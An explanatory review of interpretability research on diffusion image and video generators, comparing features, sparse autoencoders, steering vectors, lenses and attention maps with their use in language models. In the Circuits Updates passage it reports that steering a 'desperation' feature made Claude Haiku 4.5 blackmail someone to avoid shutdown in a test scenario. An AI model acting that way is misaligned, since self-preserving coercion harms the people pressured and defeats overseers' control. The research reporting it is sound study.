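# Features and Steering in Diffusion Image and Video Models, Compared with Language Models

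## How image and video generators work, and what features and steering are

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images or video by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. Most current video generators work this way, as do Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two families of image generators whose weights anyone can download. Like the language models behind chatbots, these networks hold their intermediate results as long lists of numbers, and nobody designed what the numbers mean. Interpretability researchers try to work out their meaning. One method splits the numbers into *features*, components that a person can name, such as "fur" or "legal language". Another, *steering*, changes what a network does by adding a chosen vector to the numbers while the network runs. Researchers developed both methods mainly on language models and then applied them to image and video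 generators.

### Turning noise into a picture

Training begins with a real image, x₀, and a sample of pure noise of the same size, ε. A number t between 0 and 1 sets how much of each goes into a mixture:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is only noise. The network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict the difference ε − x₀, which points from the image towards the noise. (Older models, including the first versions of Stable Diffusion, weight the image and noise differently in the mixture and predict ε alone. This difference doesn't affect anything below.) To generate an image, the program starts with random noise at t = 1, runs the network to get a predicted direction u, and moves a little against it, so the new mixture at t − Δ is xₜ − Δ·u. Each pass is one denoising step.

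A single step is usually not enough because the prediction is inexact. Many different images could have produced the same noisy mixture, and the training objective favours their average. Near t = 1, that average is a blur. After a small step, the mixture fits some images better than others, so the next prediction can be more specific. Many models take twenty to fifty steps, while others need only one to four after extra training. The starting noise comes from a random number generator, so a researcher can fix the seed and generate from the same noise twice, once with an intervention and once without.

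Denoising raw pixels would take a lot of computation, so most models use a second network, trained separately, to compress the image into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent. The model denoises the latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Video models also compress along time, so each cell of the grid represents a small patch across several frames.

### The network and the prompt

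Most denoising networks use one of two designs. The older design, the U-Net, shrinks the latent grid to a coarse bottleneck and then expands it again, with side connections that carry fine detail past the bottleneck. The diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches, treats them as a list of positions, and passes the list through dozens of blocks without changing its length. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position on its own.

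Both parts add their output to what was already there. The running total at a position is the *residual stream*, and most of the experiments below read or change its value after a given block, which is a kind of *activation*. Because the total is a sum, any vector that a researcher adds to it also reaches the later blocks. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes how, in FLUX.1, a gate computed from the noise level and a summary of the prompt rescales a block's contribution before it is added. The same block can therefore have rather different effects early and late in the denoising.

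A text encoder, a separate language network, turns the prompt into one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). In *cross-attention*, which Stable Diffusion's U-Net uses, each image position computes a query vector, and each token supplies a key and a value. How closely the query matches a token's key determines how much of that token's value goes into the image position. The token vectors stay fixed. *Joint attention* runs over text and image positions together, so the text vectors change too. FLUX.1 has 19 blocks that process text and image positions with separate weights and mix them only in joint attention, followed by 38 blocks that use the same weights for both. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, Mazur and colleagues count 512 text positions and 1,024 image positions, or one image position per 16 by 16 pixel square.

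Left to itself, a network trained like this follows prompts rather loosely. The usual remedy is *classifier-free guidance*. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

u = u(xₜ, ∅) + s·(u(xₜ, c) − u(xₜ, ∅))

With s = 1, this is the prediction for the prompt. Larger values push the image further towards what the prompt adds, but they somewhat reduce variety and, if s is very large, make colours less natural. Some newer models are trained to reproduce the guided result with s as an input, which removes the need for the second run. Guidance complicates experiments on activations. If a researcher intervenes in both runs, part of the effect may cancel in the subtraction, while the effect of intervening only in the prompted run is multiplied by s.

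### Directions, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model is also a stack of transformer blocks, but it predicts the next token of a text. Its activations are vectors of a few thousand numbers, with one vector for each token at each layer. Much of the research on these activations relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which claims that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that a larger component along that direction means more of the concept. The hypothesis is contested, and there is evidence against it in image models too. Where it holds even roughly, researchers can read or change a concept with simple arithmetic.

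A *linear probe* reads a concept from an activation h. It takes the dot product of h with a vector w, learned from labeled activations, and converts the result w·h into a probability that the concept is present. A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it.

For changing there is the *steering vector*:

h′ = h + α·v

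Here v is the direction and α the strength. The easiest way to get v is to take the average activation over examples with the concept and subtract the average over examples without it, which gives the *mean-difference vector*. In a diffusion model the experimenter also has to choose the image positions and denoising steps at which to add it. For instance, *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds the vector at every step, but only inside the outline of the object to be altered, with a strength proportional to the typical length of activations at that step.

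Both methods need someone to name the concept first. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts from the activations alone. Its motivation is the superposition hypothesis: a network can represent far more concepts than it has numbers per activation by giving them overlapping directions, and it gets away with this because only a few concepts are present at any one time. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder rebuilds the activation x from those strengths:

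z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term punishes poor reconstruction and the second, the sum of the feature strengths, punishes using many features at once. The list z is much longer than x. In one typical setup it has 73,728 entries for an activation of 2,304 numbers, and researchers usually aim for between 20 and 200 active entries per token. Each column of W_dec is the *decoder direction* of one feature. Nothing in the training gives a feature a name. A person or a language model proposes one afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which the feature is most active.

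Steering with a feature means using its decoder direction as v. A variant sets the feature's strength to a fixed value instead of adding to it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) does this and then adds back the reconstruction error, x − x̂, so that steering doesn't remove what the SAE failed to capture.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only three numbers, and the dictionary contains a direction for "red", d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and one for "round", d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1. The activation h = (3, 10, 8) is then red at strength 5 plus round at strength 10:

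5·d₁ + 10·d₂ = (3, 4, 0) + (0, 6, 8) = (3, 10, 8)

You can't see this from single numbers, because the 10 in the middle is the sum of 4 from red and 6 from round. The dot product of h and d₁ is 9.8 instead of red's true strength of 5, because the two directions overlap. An encoder can correct for the overlap. Only red contributes to the first number, so 3 / 0.6 = 5 recovers red's strength. Only round contributes to the last number, so 8 / 0.8 = 10 recovers round's. The vector that best detects red is therefore (1/0.6, 0, 0), which differs from d₁, the vector that adds red.

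Steering towards red with α = 5 adds 5·d₁, which gives h′ = (6, 14, 8). The encoder now outputs 10 for red and still outputs 10 for round. A mean-difference vector might have added roundness as well as redness. Suppose h averages (3, 10, 8) over examples with red and (0, 3, 4), which is round at strength 5, over examples without red. The difference is (3, 7, 4), or 5·d₁ + 5·d₂. It includes roundness because the red things in this sample happened to be rounder.

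In practice, dictionaries have many more directions than the activation space has dimensions. No encoder can undo every overlap between those directions at once, so the method assumes that only a few features are active at the same time.

### What the two methods achieve in language models

Early SAE results were encouraging. The first papers, in 2023, found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers, and within about a year researchers had scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). Several of these studies also reported that strengthening a feature changed the generated text in the expected way, but they did not compare this with simpler ways of getting the same change.

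*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting and steering concepts in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature labels. In the detection test, methods had to tell texts with the concept from texts without it, and were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the steering test, they had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any one of them is low. The supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept.

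| Method | Detection | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Vector trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

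Prompting steered the model better than any intervention on its activations. The probe's direction was among the best for recognising a concept but among the worst for producing it. Likewise, choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. For all the vectors, a larger steering strength α made the answers less relevant to the instruction. Wu and colleagues concede that the feature labels were partly to blame for the SAEs' result, because the automatic pipeline that wrote them tended to describe single words and miss broader ideas.

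In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered the explanation that the features that respond to a concept are mostly different from the features that produce it. They gave every feature two scores. The input score is high if the tokens that activate a feature are also the tokens its decoder direction promotes in the model's vocabulary. For the output score, they amplified the feature while running the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and measured how far the promoted tokens rose among the predictions. One feature in an early layer of Gemma responds to the word "primary" and scored 0.82 for input and practically zero for output. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". A "hair" feature in a later layer scored 0 for input and 0.81 for output,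 and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few features scored high on both. Features with high input scores clustered in the first half of the network, and those with high output scores in the last third.

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. With this filter, AxBench scores at two layers of Gemma-2-9B were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. But their own run without the filter already reached 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for only part of the gain. The filtered average also excludes features that fell below the cutoff, while the rival methods were scored on all 500 concepts. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

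Later work has narrowed the gap further but not closed it. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several of the forums, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. Because they kept at most the fifty best matches per forum, this is good evidence that some features steer well, but much weaker evidence that a dictionary contains a good feature for whatever concept a user has in mind. They call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that success did not rise steadily as the number of top-ranked features grew, and that randomly swapping some of them for lower-ranked ones sometimes worked better.

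An example in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) illustrates the selection problem. When the company's model is asked for the colour of grass, it activates two features that both look like "green", with similar top examples and similar promoted words. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", but suppressing the other, which turns out to concern green as a colour code in software, changes nothing. The researchers then built ten such groups of lookalikes and had a strong language model rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing would average 0.5, the model scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it was also told which later features each candidate feeds into. The test is small, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary. Still, the right feature can have a large effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to take part in a test scenario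 where it could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Strengthening one "desperation" feature made it blackmail, while the other candidates had no effect.

Steering vectors built from labelled examples can also be unreliable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested them on 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. The average effect was often in the intended direction, but it varied a good deal between samples, and some behaviours hardly changed. Vectors were more reliable when the individual differences averaged to make them pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector's direction. Both conditions are easy to check before steering.

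It is harder to tell whether SAE features are the components a network really uses, because nobody has a list of the true components. Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve results on other measures. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns coarse and fine features together, reconstructed slightly worse than the other designs but separated concepts much better. They also measured a fault called absorption, in which a feature for "starts with S" fires on most such words but skips a few because more specific features fire on them instead.

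Researchers have since questioned these measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two measures in the SAEBench suite could get worse the longer an SAE trained. When the SAEs were similar, different measures gave almost unrelated rankings, with an average correlation of 0.08. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features common and most rare, as in real data. All four SAE designs they tested explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent. On real language models, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near random values. These versions scored close to the ordinary SAEs on how well a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits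 of facts (0.73 against 0.72).

This is less damning than it may sound, because in the mildest of the random versions each decoder direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, which left about a third of its squared length free to change during training. Still, nameable features and good reconstruction are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own parts, and the same will be true of dictionaries of image features.

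Researchers have also used features to explain whole computations. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues published a method for language models called circuit tracing. It replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, and then calculates how much each active feature contributes to later ones. This produces a graph of the intermediate steps behind one output, which researchers can test by suppressing features in the graph. Mazur and colleagues later adapted the method to FLUX.

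The two best-known industrial teams have meanwhile scaled back their ambitions for this kind of complete decomposition. Google DeepMind's group announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable benefits. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, away from fully decomposing models and towards catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

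## Why these models are harder to read than language models

Many interpretability methods for language models rely on specifics of how those models work, such as the output being a choice from a fixed list of tokens, or the next token coming from a single position. Image and video generators differ in both of these ways and several others, so some of the methods need a substitute and others don't apply at all. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes another, practical problem. A diffusion system combines a text encoder, a denoising network, guidance and a decoder, and researchers have mostly studied these components in isolation, with separate tools, while language-model researchers share general libraries such as TransformerLens.

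### No output vocabulary

The *logit lens*, a technique from 2020, shows what a language model would predict if it stopped at an early layer. Normally the model normalises the activation after its last layer and multiplies it by a matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens does the same with the activation h_ℓ after an earlier layer ℓ:

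scores at layer ℓ = U · norm(h_ℓ)

A researcher can then list the top tokens at each layer and see where the final answer first appears. This method needs no training, and it can work because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so early activations often use roughly the same directions as late ones. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper's tuned lens recovers them by training a small correction for each layer.

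An image generator's last layer turns the activation at each position into a small patch of the predicted direction u, not into scores for a list of tokens. Applying that layer to an earlier activation would give another patch of numbers, none of them labeled with a word.

Researchers can still look at the *predicted clean image*. Because u estimates ε − x₀, subtracting t times u from the noisy mixture leaves an estimate of the image:

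x̂₀ = xₜ − t·u

The decoder can turn x̂₀ into a picture after any denoising step. But this picture comes from the output of the whole network, so it can't show what one block contributes. It is also blurry at early steps.

The activations can contain more detail than the blurry predicted image shows. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer questions about the final image from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network compresses the grid of image activations into 64 vectors, which enter the language model in place of word vectors. Training used 500,000 generated images and about 2.5 million question-answer pairs. The most informative test questions were about details the prompt left open, such as the colour of someone's clothes. At step 6 of 28, the trained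 language model got 66.6% of these right. A vision-language model that saw the predicted clean image got 43.5%, and the trained language model without any activations got 35.9% by guessing.

Part of the gap may come from training, since the reader was trained on this kind of question and the vision-language model had no special training on half-finished images. Each reader also covers only one denoising step and takes more than eight days to train on a single A100 GPU, whereas the logit lens needs almost no compute. Still, the answers improved in a plausible order. Accuracy on layout, lighting and viewpoint improved little after step 6, while accuracy on colour, clothing and texture kept rising. As Yamamoto and colleagues note, a wrong answer at an early step could mean either that the information isn't there yet or that the reader can't extract it.

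For the text encoder there is a much closer counterpart to the logit lens. Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, take the encoder's activations after layer ℓ, apply its final normalisation, and give the result to the image generator as if it were the finished encoding of the prompt:

image at layer ℓ = Diff(norm(h_ℓ))

This method needs no training either, and its output is a picture instead of a list of words. The tests covered every fourth layer of two encoders, CLIP in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and T5 in Deep Floyd. In Deep Floyd, prompts for a single object mostly began to give correct images between layers 4 and 16. Prompts for a coloured object did so between layers 16 and 20, and prompts for two coloured objects between layers 20 and 24. Earlier layers often produced the right objects in the wrong relation. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a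 cloud, layer 20 gave clouds as frosting, and only the last layer gave a cake on a cloud. Rare animals also took more layers to appear than common ones.

The image generator never saw these intermediate activations in training, so an object may be missing from the image even if the encoder had already represented it. The tuned lens paper found the same weakness in the logit lens. The Diffusion Lens also shows a whole layer at once, without separating what its individual parts contribute. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) adapts the idea to image encoders and tries to show those separate contributions.

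Diffusion models that write text are a useful comparison because they have a vocabulary and also run in many steps. The vocabulary helps in reading them, but it may not be enough. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applied a logit lens to four of these models at each step and measured how often the top token matched the final text. In two small models the match improved gradually across layers and steps, while in two larger ones, DREAM and LLaDA, it jumped at particular layers. However, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports difficulty getting the lens to work well on intermediate layers between steps, and leaves the reason open.

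### One network, many noise levels

A language model does the same kind of job at every token, so a probe or an SAE trained on one large body of text usually works on similar text. A denoising network's input changes from pure noise to an almost clean picture over the denoising steps, so an average activation computed at one step can be wrong at another. This affects probes and mean-difference vectors as well as dictionaries such as SAEs.

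How much the denoising step matters varies between studies. When Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders on FLUX.1 without the denoising step as an input, those for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Yamamoto and colleagues' readers worked at steps close to the one they were trained on but were less accurate at distant ones. But in *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-step version of Stable Diffusion XL, then used the same features to edit images in a twenty-step version without retraining. These results are compatible because a direction can still change an image in the intended way even if it no longer reconstructs the activations accurately.

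Repeated steps also make causes harder to locate. If a researcher changes an activation at step 5, the inputs to step 6 and every later step change too. The final image therefore reflects both the intervention and the network's response to it over the remaining steps. Many studies reduce this problem by using models that finish in one to four steps, but the mechanism they find may differ from the one in a twenty-step model.

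### Thousands of positions at once

A language model uses the activation at the last position to predict the next token, so a researcher trying to change that prediction can add a vector at that position alone. An image generator updates the whole image together. In FLUX.1, a dog or a painting style may involve hundreds of the 1,024 image positions. When Mazur and colleagues traced what activates one image feature at one position and one step, the resulting graph typically had about 10,000 nodes before they merged positions.

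Video makes this much worse. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control*, work out the size for Wan 2.1-14B, an open-weight video model, when it generates 41 frames of 832 by 480 pixels. Compression turns the 41 frames into 11 slots in time, and each slot has 30 rows and 52 columns, so one position covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Each position has an activation of 5,120 numbers:

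11 × 30 × 52 = 17,160 positions

17,160 × 5,120 = 87,859,200 numbers

That is the activation after one block at one denoising step. Some steering methods for language models also need the *Jacobian*, a matrix of how a small change in each number at one layer affects each number at the next. For n numbers, it has n² entries. The table below assumes four bytes per entry and compares Wan with a single token in Gemma-2-2B, the small language model from the previous section's steering benchmark.

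| | One token, Gemma-2-2B | Whole video, Wan 2.1-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers after one block | 2,304 | 87,859,200 |
| Entries in the Jacobian | 5.3 million | 7.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Memory for the Jacobian | 21 megabytes | 31 petabytes |

The comparison is a little unfair, since a long text also has thousands of positions, but a language-model researcher can often ignore all except the last one. Simple steering of a video model doesn't need the Jacobian, because the same 5,120 numbers can be applied to every position. The Jacobian's size rules out methods that treat every position separately and also model how positions affect each other.

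One way around this is to steer the text instead. Hong and colleagues mostly add one vector of a few thousand numbers to all the text tokens. They can't steer only the last token, as is common with language models, because the video network uses the whole encoded prompt, and the prompt's meaning is spread across many tokens. An earlier method uses a language model to choose the relevant tokens, but Hong and colleagues consider this unreliable for prompts written to get around safety filters.

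The relevant positions can also be surprising. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen-Image, whose text encoder is a language model that takes input formatted as a chat. The software therefore adds a fixed template to every prompt and passes five of the template's tokens, such as the marker that ends the user's turn, to the image network along with the prompt. These tokens carry almost no information about the particular prompt when they arrive, and replacing them with an average over 100 other prompts usually left the image nearly the same. Yet for the prompt "An apple", image positions gave them about eleven times as much attention as they gave the prompt itself.

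Li and colleagues then blocked attention between chosen groups of positions. Preventing the template tokens from attending to the prompt had little effect, but preventing them from attending to the image positions made the apple disappear if the block covered the first two layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the first layer moves the meaning from the prompt to the image positions, and the second moves it from there to the template tokens, where later layers can use it.

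Another test copied parts of the attention computation from a run generating a banana into a run generating an apple. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate attention patterns. Copying the heads that attended most to the prompt words failed to produce a banana. Copying 18% of all heads was enough when the copying started with those that attended least to the prompt words. These tests used a single denoising step and very simple prompts, but a larger test had a similar result. Removing the quarter of heads that attended most to the prompt, during the last 80% of steps, lowered the score on a prompt-following benchmark only from 76.1 to 74.7. Those heads stayed in place for the first steps, so they may still matter early on. Even so, a map of attention to the prompt is a poor guide to where the network represents the prompt's meaning.

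### A separate network for the prompt

A language model processes the prompt and produces the answer in one network, so an experiment on that network can in principle find every step between them. In most image and video generators, a separate text encoder processes the prompt before denoising begins, so studying only the denoising network may miss part of the computation. These encoders can be large. Those used in newer models such as FLUX.2 include one with about 24 billion parameters (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, 2026).

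One study tested how much of the text encoder's computation the image network needs. It replaced the vector for each word in a prompt with an average over unrelated sentences that have the same word in the same position. This keeps the word's meaning and position but removes everything the encoder computed from the rest of the prompt, such as which object an adjective describes. A vision-language model then compared the resulting image with one made from the full encoding. The study covered three diffusion transformers, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. For most combinations of model and benchmark, the averaged vectors did at least as well as the full encoding in 65% or more of cases. The full encoding did at least as well as the averaged vectors in 70 to 90% of cases, so removing the context made the results worse, but by a fairly small amount.

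The U-Nets failed almost completely on a set of difficult prompts, with success rates of 4% for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Because these models also use different encoders, Spingarn and colleagues compared a diffusion transformer and a U-Net with the same T5 encoder on simple synthetic scenes. The rate was 68% for the transformer and 26% for the U-Net. This difference affects how to read Diffusion Lens, in which Toker and colleagues found that the encoder gradually works out which colour belongs to which object. Both of their image generators were U-Nets, and in a diffusion transformer the image network may do much of this matching itself.

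However, without context, the diffusion transformers did badly on prompts for images containing written words, with rates of 24% to 37%, apparently because quotation marks change how the encoder represents a word. Rates were also low for long, detailed prompts, at 42% to 57%. So where to look for a concept depends on the architecture and the kind of prompt.

### Naming and judging by eye

A researcher can get a first idea of what a language-model feature does by listing the vocabulary tokens that its decoder direction promotes. Arad and colleagues' output score, which selects features that steer well, also depends on those tokens and has no direct equivalent for images. An image-model feature has to be named from the pictures that activate it most. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) does this for features in FLUX, using a language model to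 write the explanations. Such pictures may share a subject, a colour and a camera angle, so it can be hard to tell which of these the feature represents.

Judging whether an edit succeeded is difficult for similar reasons. Prakash and colleagues trained an intervention to add spectacles to the people and characters in Stable Diffusion XL images. For the prompt "A photo of Jack Sparrow", applying it in the last part of the U-Net worked best, but the resulting image had the lowest prompt-matching score, 0.25 compared with 0.32 before the edit. This is because the score measures similarity to a prompt that doesn't mention spectacles, so using it alone to choose between the edits would have led to a worse choice.

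Most studies therefore ask people or vision-language models specific questions about each image. Toker and colleagues collected about 66,560 answers, 37% of them from GPT-4V, after checking that it largely agreed with their human annotators. Mazur and colleagues' annotators didn't know which image had the intervention. Where three people labelled the same images, agreement between pairs was 0.71 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yamamoto and colleagues used only AI judges. Two of the judges agreed on more than 90% of the reader's answers, so the results are less likely to reflect a quirk of one judge, but both could still make the same mistakes.

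### What is easier with images

Features in image models are in some ways easier to read than those in language models, because a feature has a strength at every image position and researchers can draw it as a map over the picture. Surkov and colleagues show such maps for features they call "water", "shelves" and "roof edges". If a feature is active only along the edge of a roof, it probably doesn't stand for houses in general. However, a feature may also affect parts of the image where the map shows it inactive, because attention carries information between positions.

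Starting from the same seed also gives a matched comparison. Text tends to diverge once a single word changes, but two images from the same noise often share most of their layout, which makes unwanted changes easier to see and measure. Yamamoto and colleagues used such pairs to compare two ways of adding an attribute such as rain or a pencil-sketch style. The first trained a small set of added weights until their reader gave the desired answers. The second, Concept Sliders, trained such weights from pairs of prompts. When the edited images had to stay close to the originals, the first method succeeded in 41% of cases and the second in 17%. With a looser limit, the rates were 81% and 76%, so without the paired images the two methods might have looked almost equally good.

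Researchers can generate from an empty prompt with a single feature switched on, to see what that feature produces by itself. Surkov and colleagues describe this test as unexplored in language models. But Li and colleagues found that Qwen-Image responds to an empty prompt with a generic portrait of a person, so in that model researchers would have to separate the feature's effect from the portrait.

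### Which models researchers can study

All of these experiments need access to a model's activations, and most also need its weights. The studies above use models that anyone can download, including several versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, as well as Qwen-Image and Wan 2.1. Closed services such as Midjourney or Google's Veo give users only the finished image or video. Their developers could run the same experiments internally, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with SAEs on their own language models.

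Some closed generators may also need different methods. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in 2025, it described the system as autoregressive, meaning it produces an image piece by piece, as a language model produces text. If such a model chooses each piece from a fixed list, a logit lens becomes possible again, although the entries in that list have no names. Results from open diffusion models may not carry over to such a system. Spingarn and colleagues' experiments show that they don't always carry over even between open architectures.

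## Edit directions, attention maps and depth probes

Before researchers trained sparse autoencoders on image models, they studied these models with simpler tools: directions that edit an image, maps that link words to image regions, and probes trained to read properties such as depth. Most of this work dates from 2022 and 2023 and concerns U-Nets, though some of it now has a counterpart for diffusion transformers.

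### Edit directions in the U-Net bottleneck

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) looked for a place in a trained U-Net where a small change to the activations would edit one attribute of the image, such as a person's expression. Most of their models took no text prompt and generated only one kind of image, such as faces, dogs or churches.

The obvious approach is to shift the network's noise prediction ε̂ at every step, but this has almost no effect. In these older models, a denoising step first estimates the clean image and then adds back slightly less noise than before:

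x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ)·ε̂) / √aₜ

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁·x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁)·ε̂

Here aₜ rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. Adding Δ to ε̂ lowers the first term of the second line and raises the last term by nearly the same amount. For example, if aₜ is 0.50 and aₜ₋₁ is 0.51, the changes are −0.714·Δ and +0.700·Δ, which leaves only −0.014·Δ. Kwon and colleagues avoided this cancellation by using the shifted prediction in x̂₀ and the original prediction in the last term. They call this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp.

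Because a shift to ε̂ that worked on one image distorted others, they also moved the edit earlier in the network, to the activations h at the U-Net's bottleneck. They named the space of these activations *h-space*. In the U-Net they illustrate, the bottleneck is an 8 by 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Editing any of the first six layers hardly changed the image, while editing layers well after the bottleneck caused severe artefacts.

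To find the change Δh that adds a smile, Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, a pair of networks that represent images and texts in a shared space. They trained a small network to compute Δh from h and the denoising step, so that the edit moved the image in that space in the same direction as the text moves when "face" becomes "smiling face". A second loss term penalised differences from the original image. Training took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. They applied the edit only in the early steps, which determine the large-scale content. These were roughly the first half of the process for a smile and the first two thirds for a Frida Kahlo self-portrait.

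The edits behaved much like steering vectors. A Δh found for one image had the same effect on others. Multiplying it by a larger number strengthened the smile, and multiplying it by a negative number reversed the effect, although training had never used negative values. Adding the Δh for "young" to the one for "sad" produced both changes. A single Δh, averaged over 20 images and all edited steps, worked almost as well as a separate one for each image and step. However, this average still has a different vector at each of the 64 positions. It may work across faces partly because the training photographs place the eyes and mouth in similar positions.

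The evidence for adding and scaling is mainly example images, but Kwon and colleagues also had 80 people compare their h-space edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. Participants preferred the h-space edits in 95% of comparisons for ordinary facial expressions, but only 63% for changes unlike anything in the training data, such as turning a person into a Pixar character. The edits rarely changed the overall style or surrounding objects. In a model trained on many kinds of objects, even one class had no single direction. One orange, several oranges and a cut orange all needed different edits.

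*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) later found that an ordinary denoising step gives very similar edits if the direction is rescaled, which avoids running the U-Net twice per step. The asymmetric step therefore amplifies an edit but isn't necessary for it. Researchers still use h-space. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that different artists' styles form separate clusters in h-space at every denoising step, and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds a new editing method on it.

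Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so they have no direct equivalent of h-space. Researchers can still look for edit directions in the residual stream, but an attribute may not change along a straight line there. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) tested FLUX.1 with prompts for five ordered stages of an attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, using the same starting noise each time. The activations for the middle stages lay off the straight line between the two ends. Moving along that line tended to leave the hair unchanged for a while and then switch it abruptly.

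Butt and colleagues then fitted a curve through all five stages and steered along it. In one-step FLUX.1, the curve scored 0.170 and the straight direction scored 0.108 on a measure of how well the change in the image matches the change in the text. So a straight direction can connect two versions of an attribute without passing through the versions in between.

### Maps from words to image regions

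Steering changes an image, whereas an attention map shows where a word sends information while the model generates it. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, produced such maps for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their method, DAAM, takes each word's grids of cross-attention scores, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up:

map for a word at (x, y) = sum of its enlarged scores at (x, y) over all layers, heads and denoising steps

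Keeping only the places where the sum reaches, say, 40% of its maximum gives an outline of the region. Tang and colleagues compared these outlines with hand-drawn ones, scoring each match as the area both cover divided by the area either covers. On images generated from ordinary captions, DAAM scored 64.8% for 80 common kinds of objects, compared with 84.0% for the best network trained to outline them. Marking the whole image would have scored 20.4%. People rated the maps for verbs and adjectives about "good" and those for numbers and adverbs closer to "fair".

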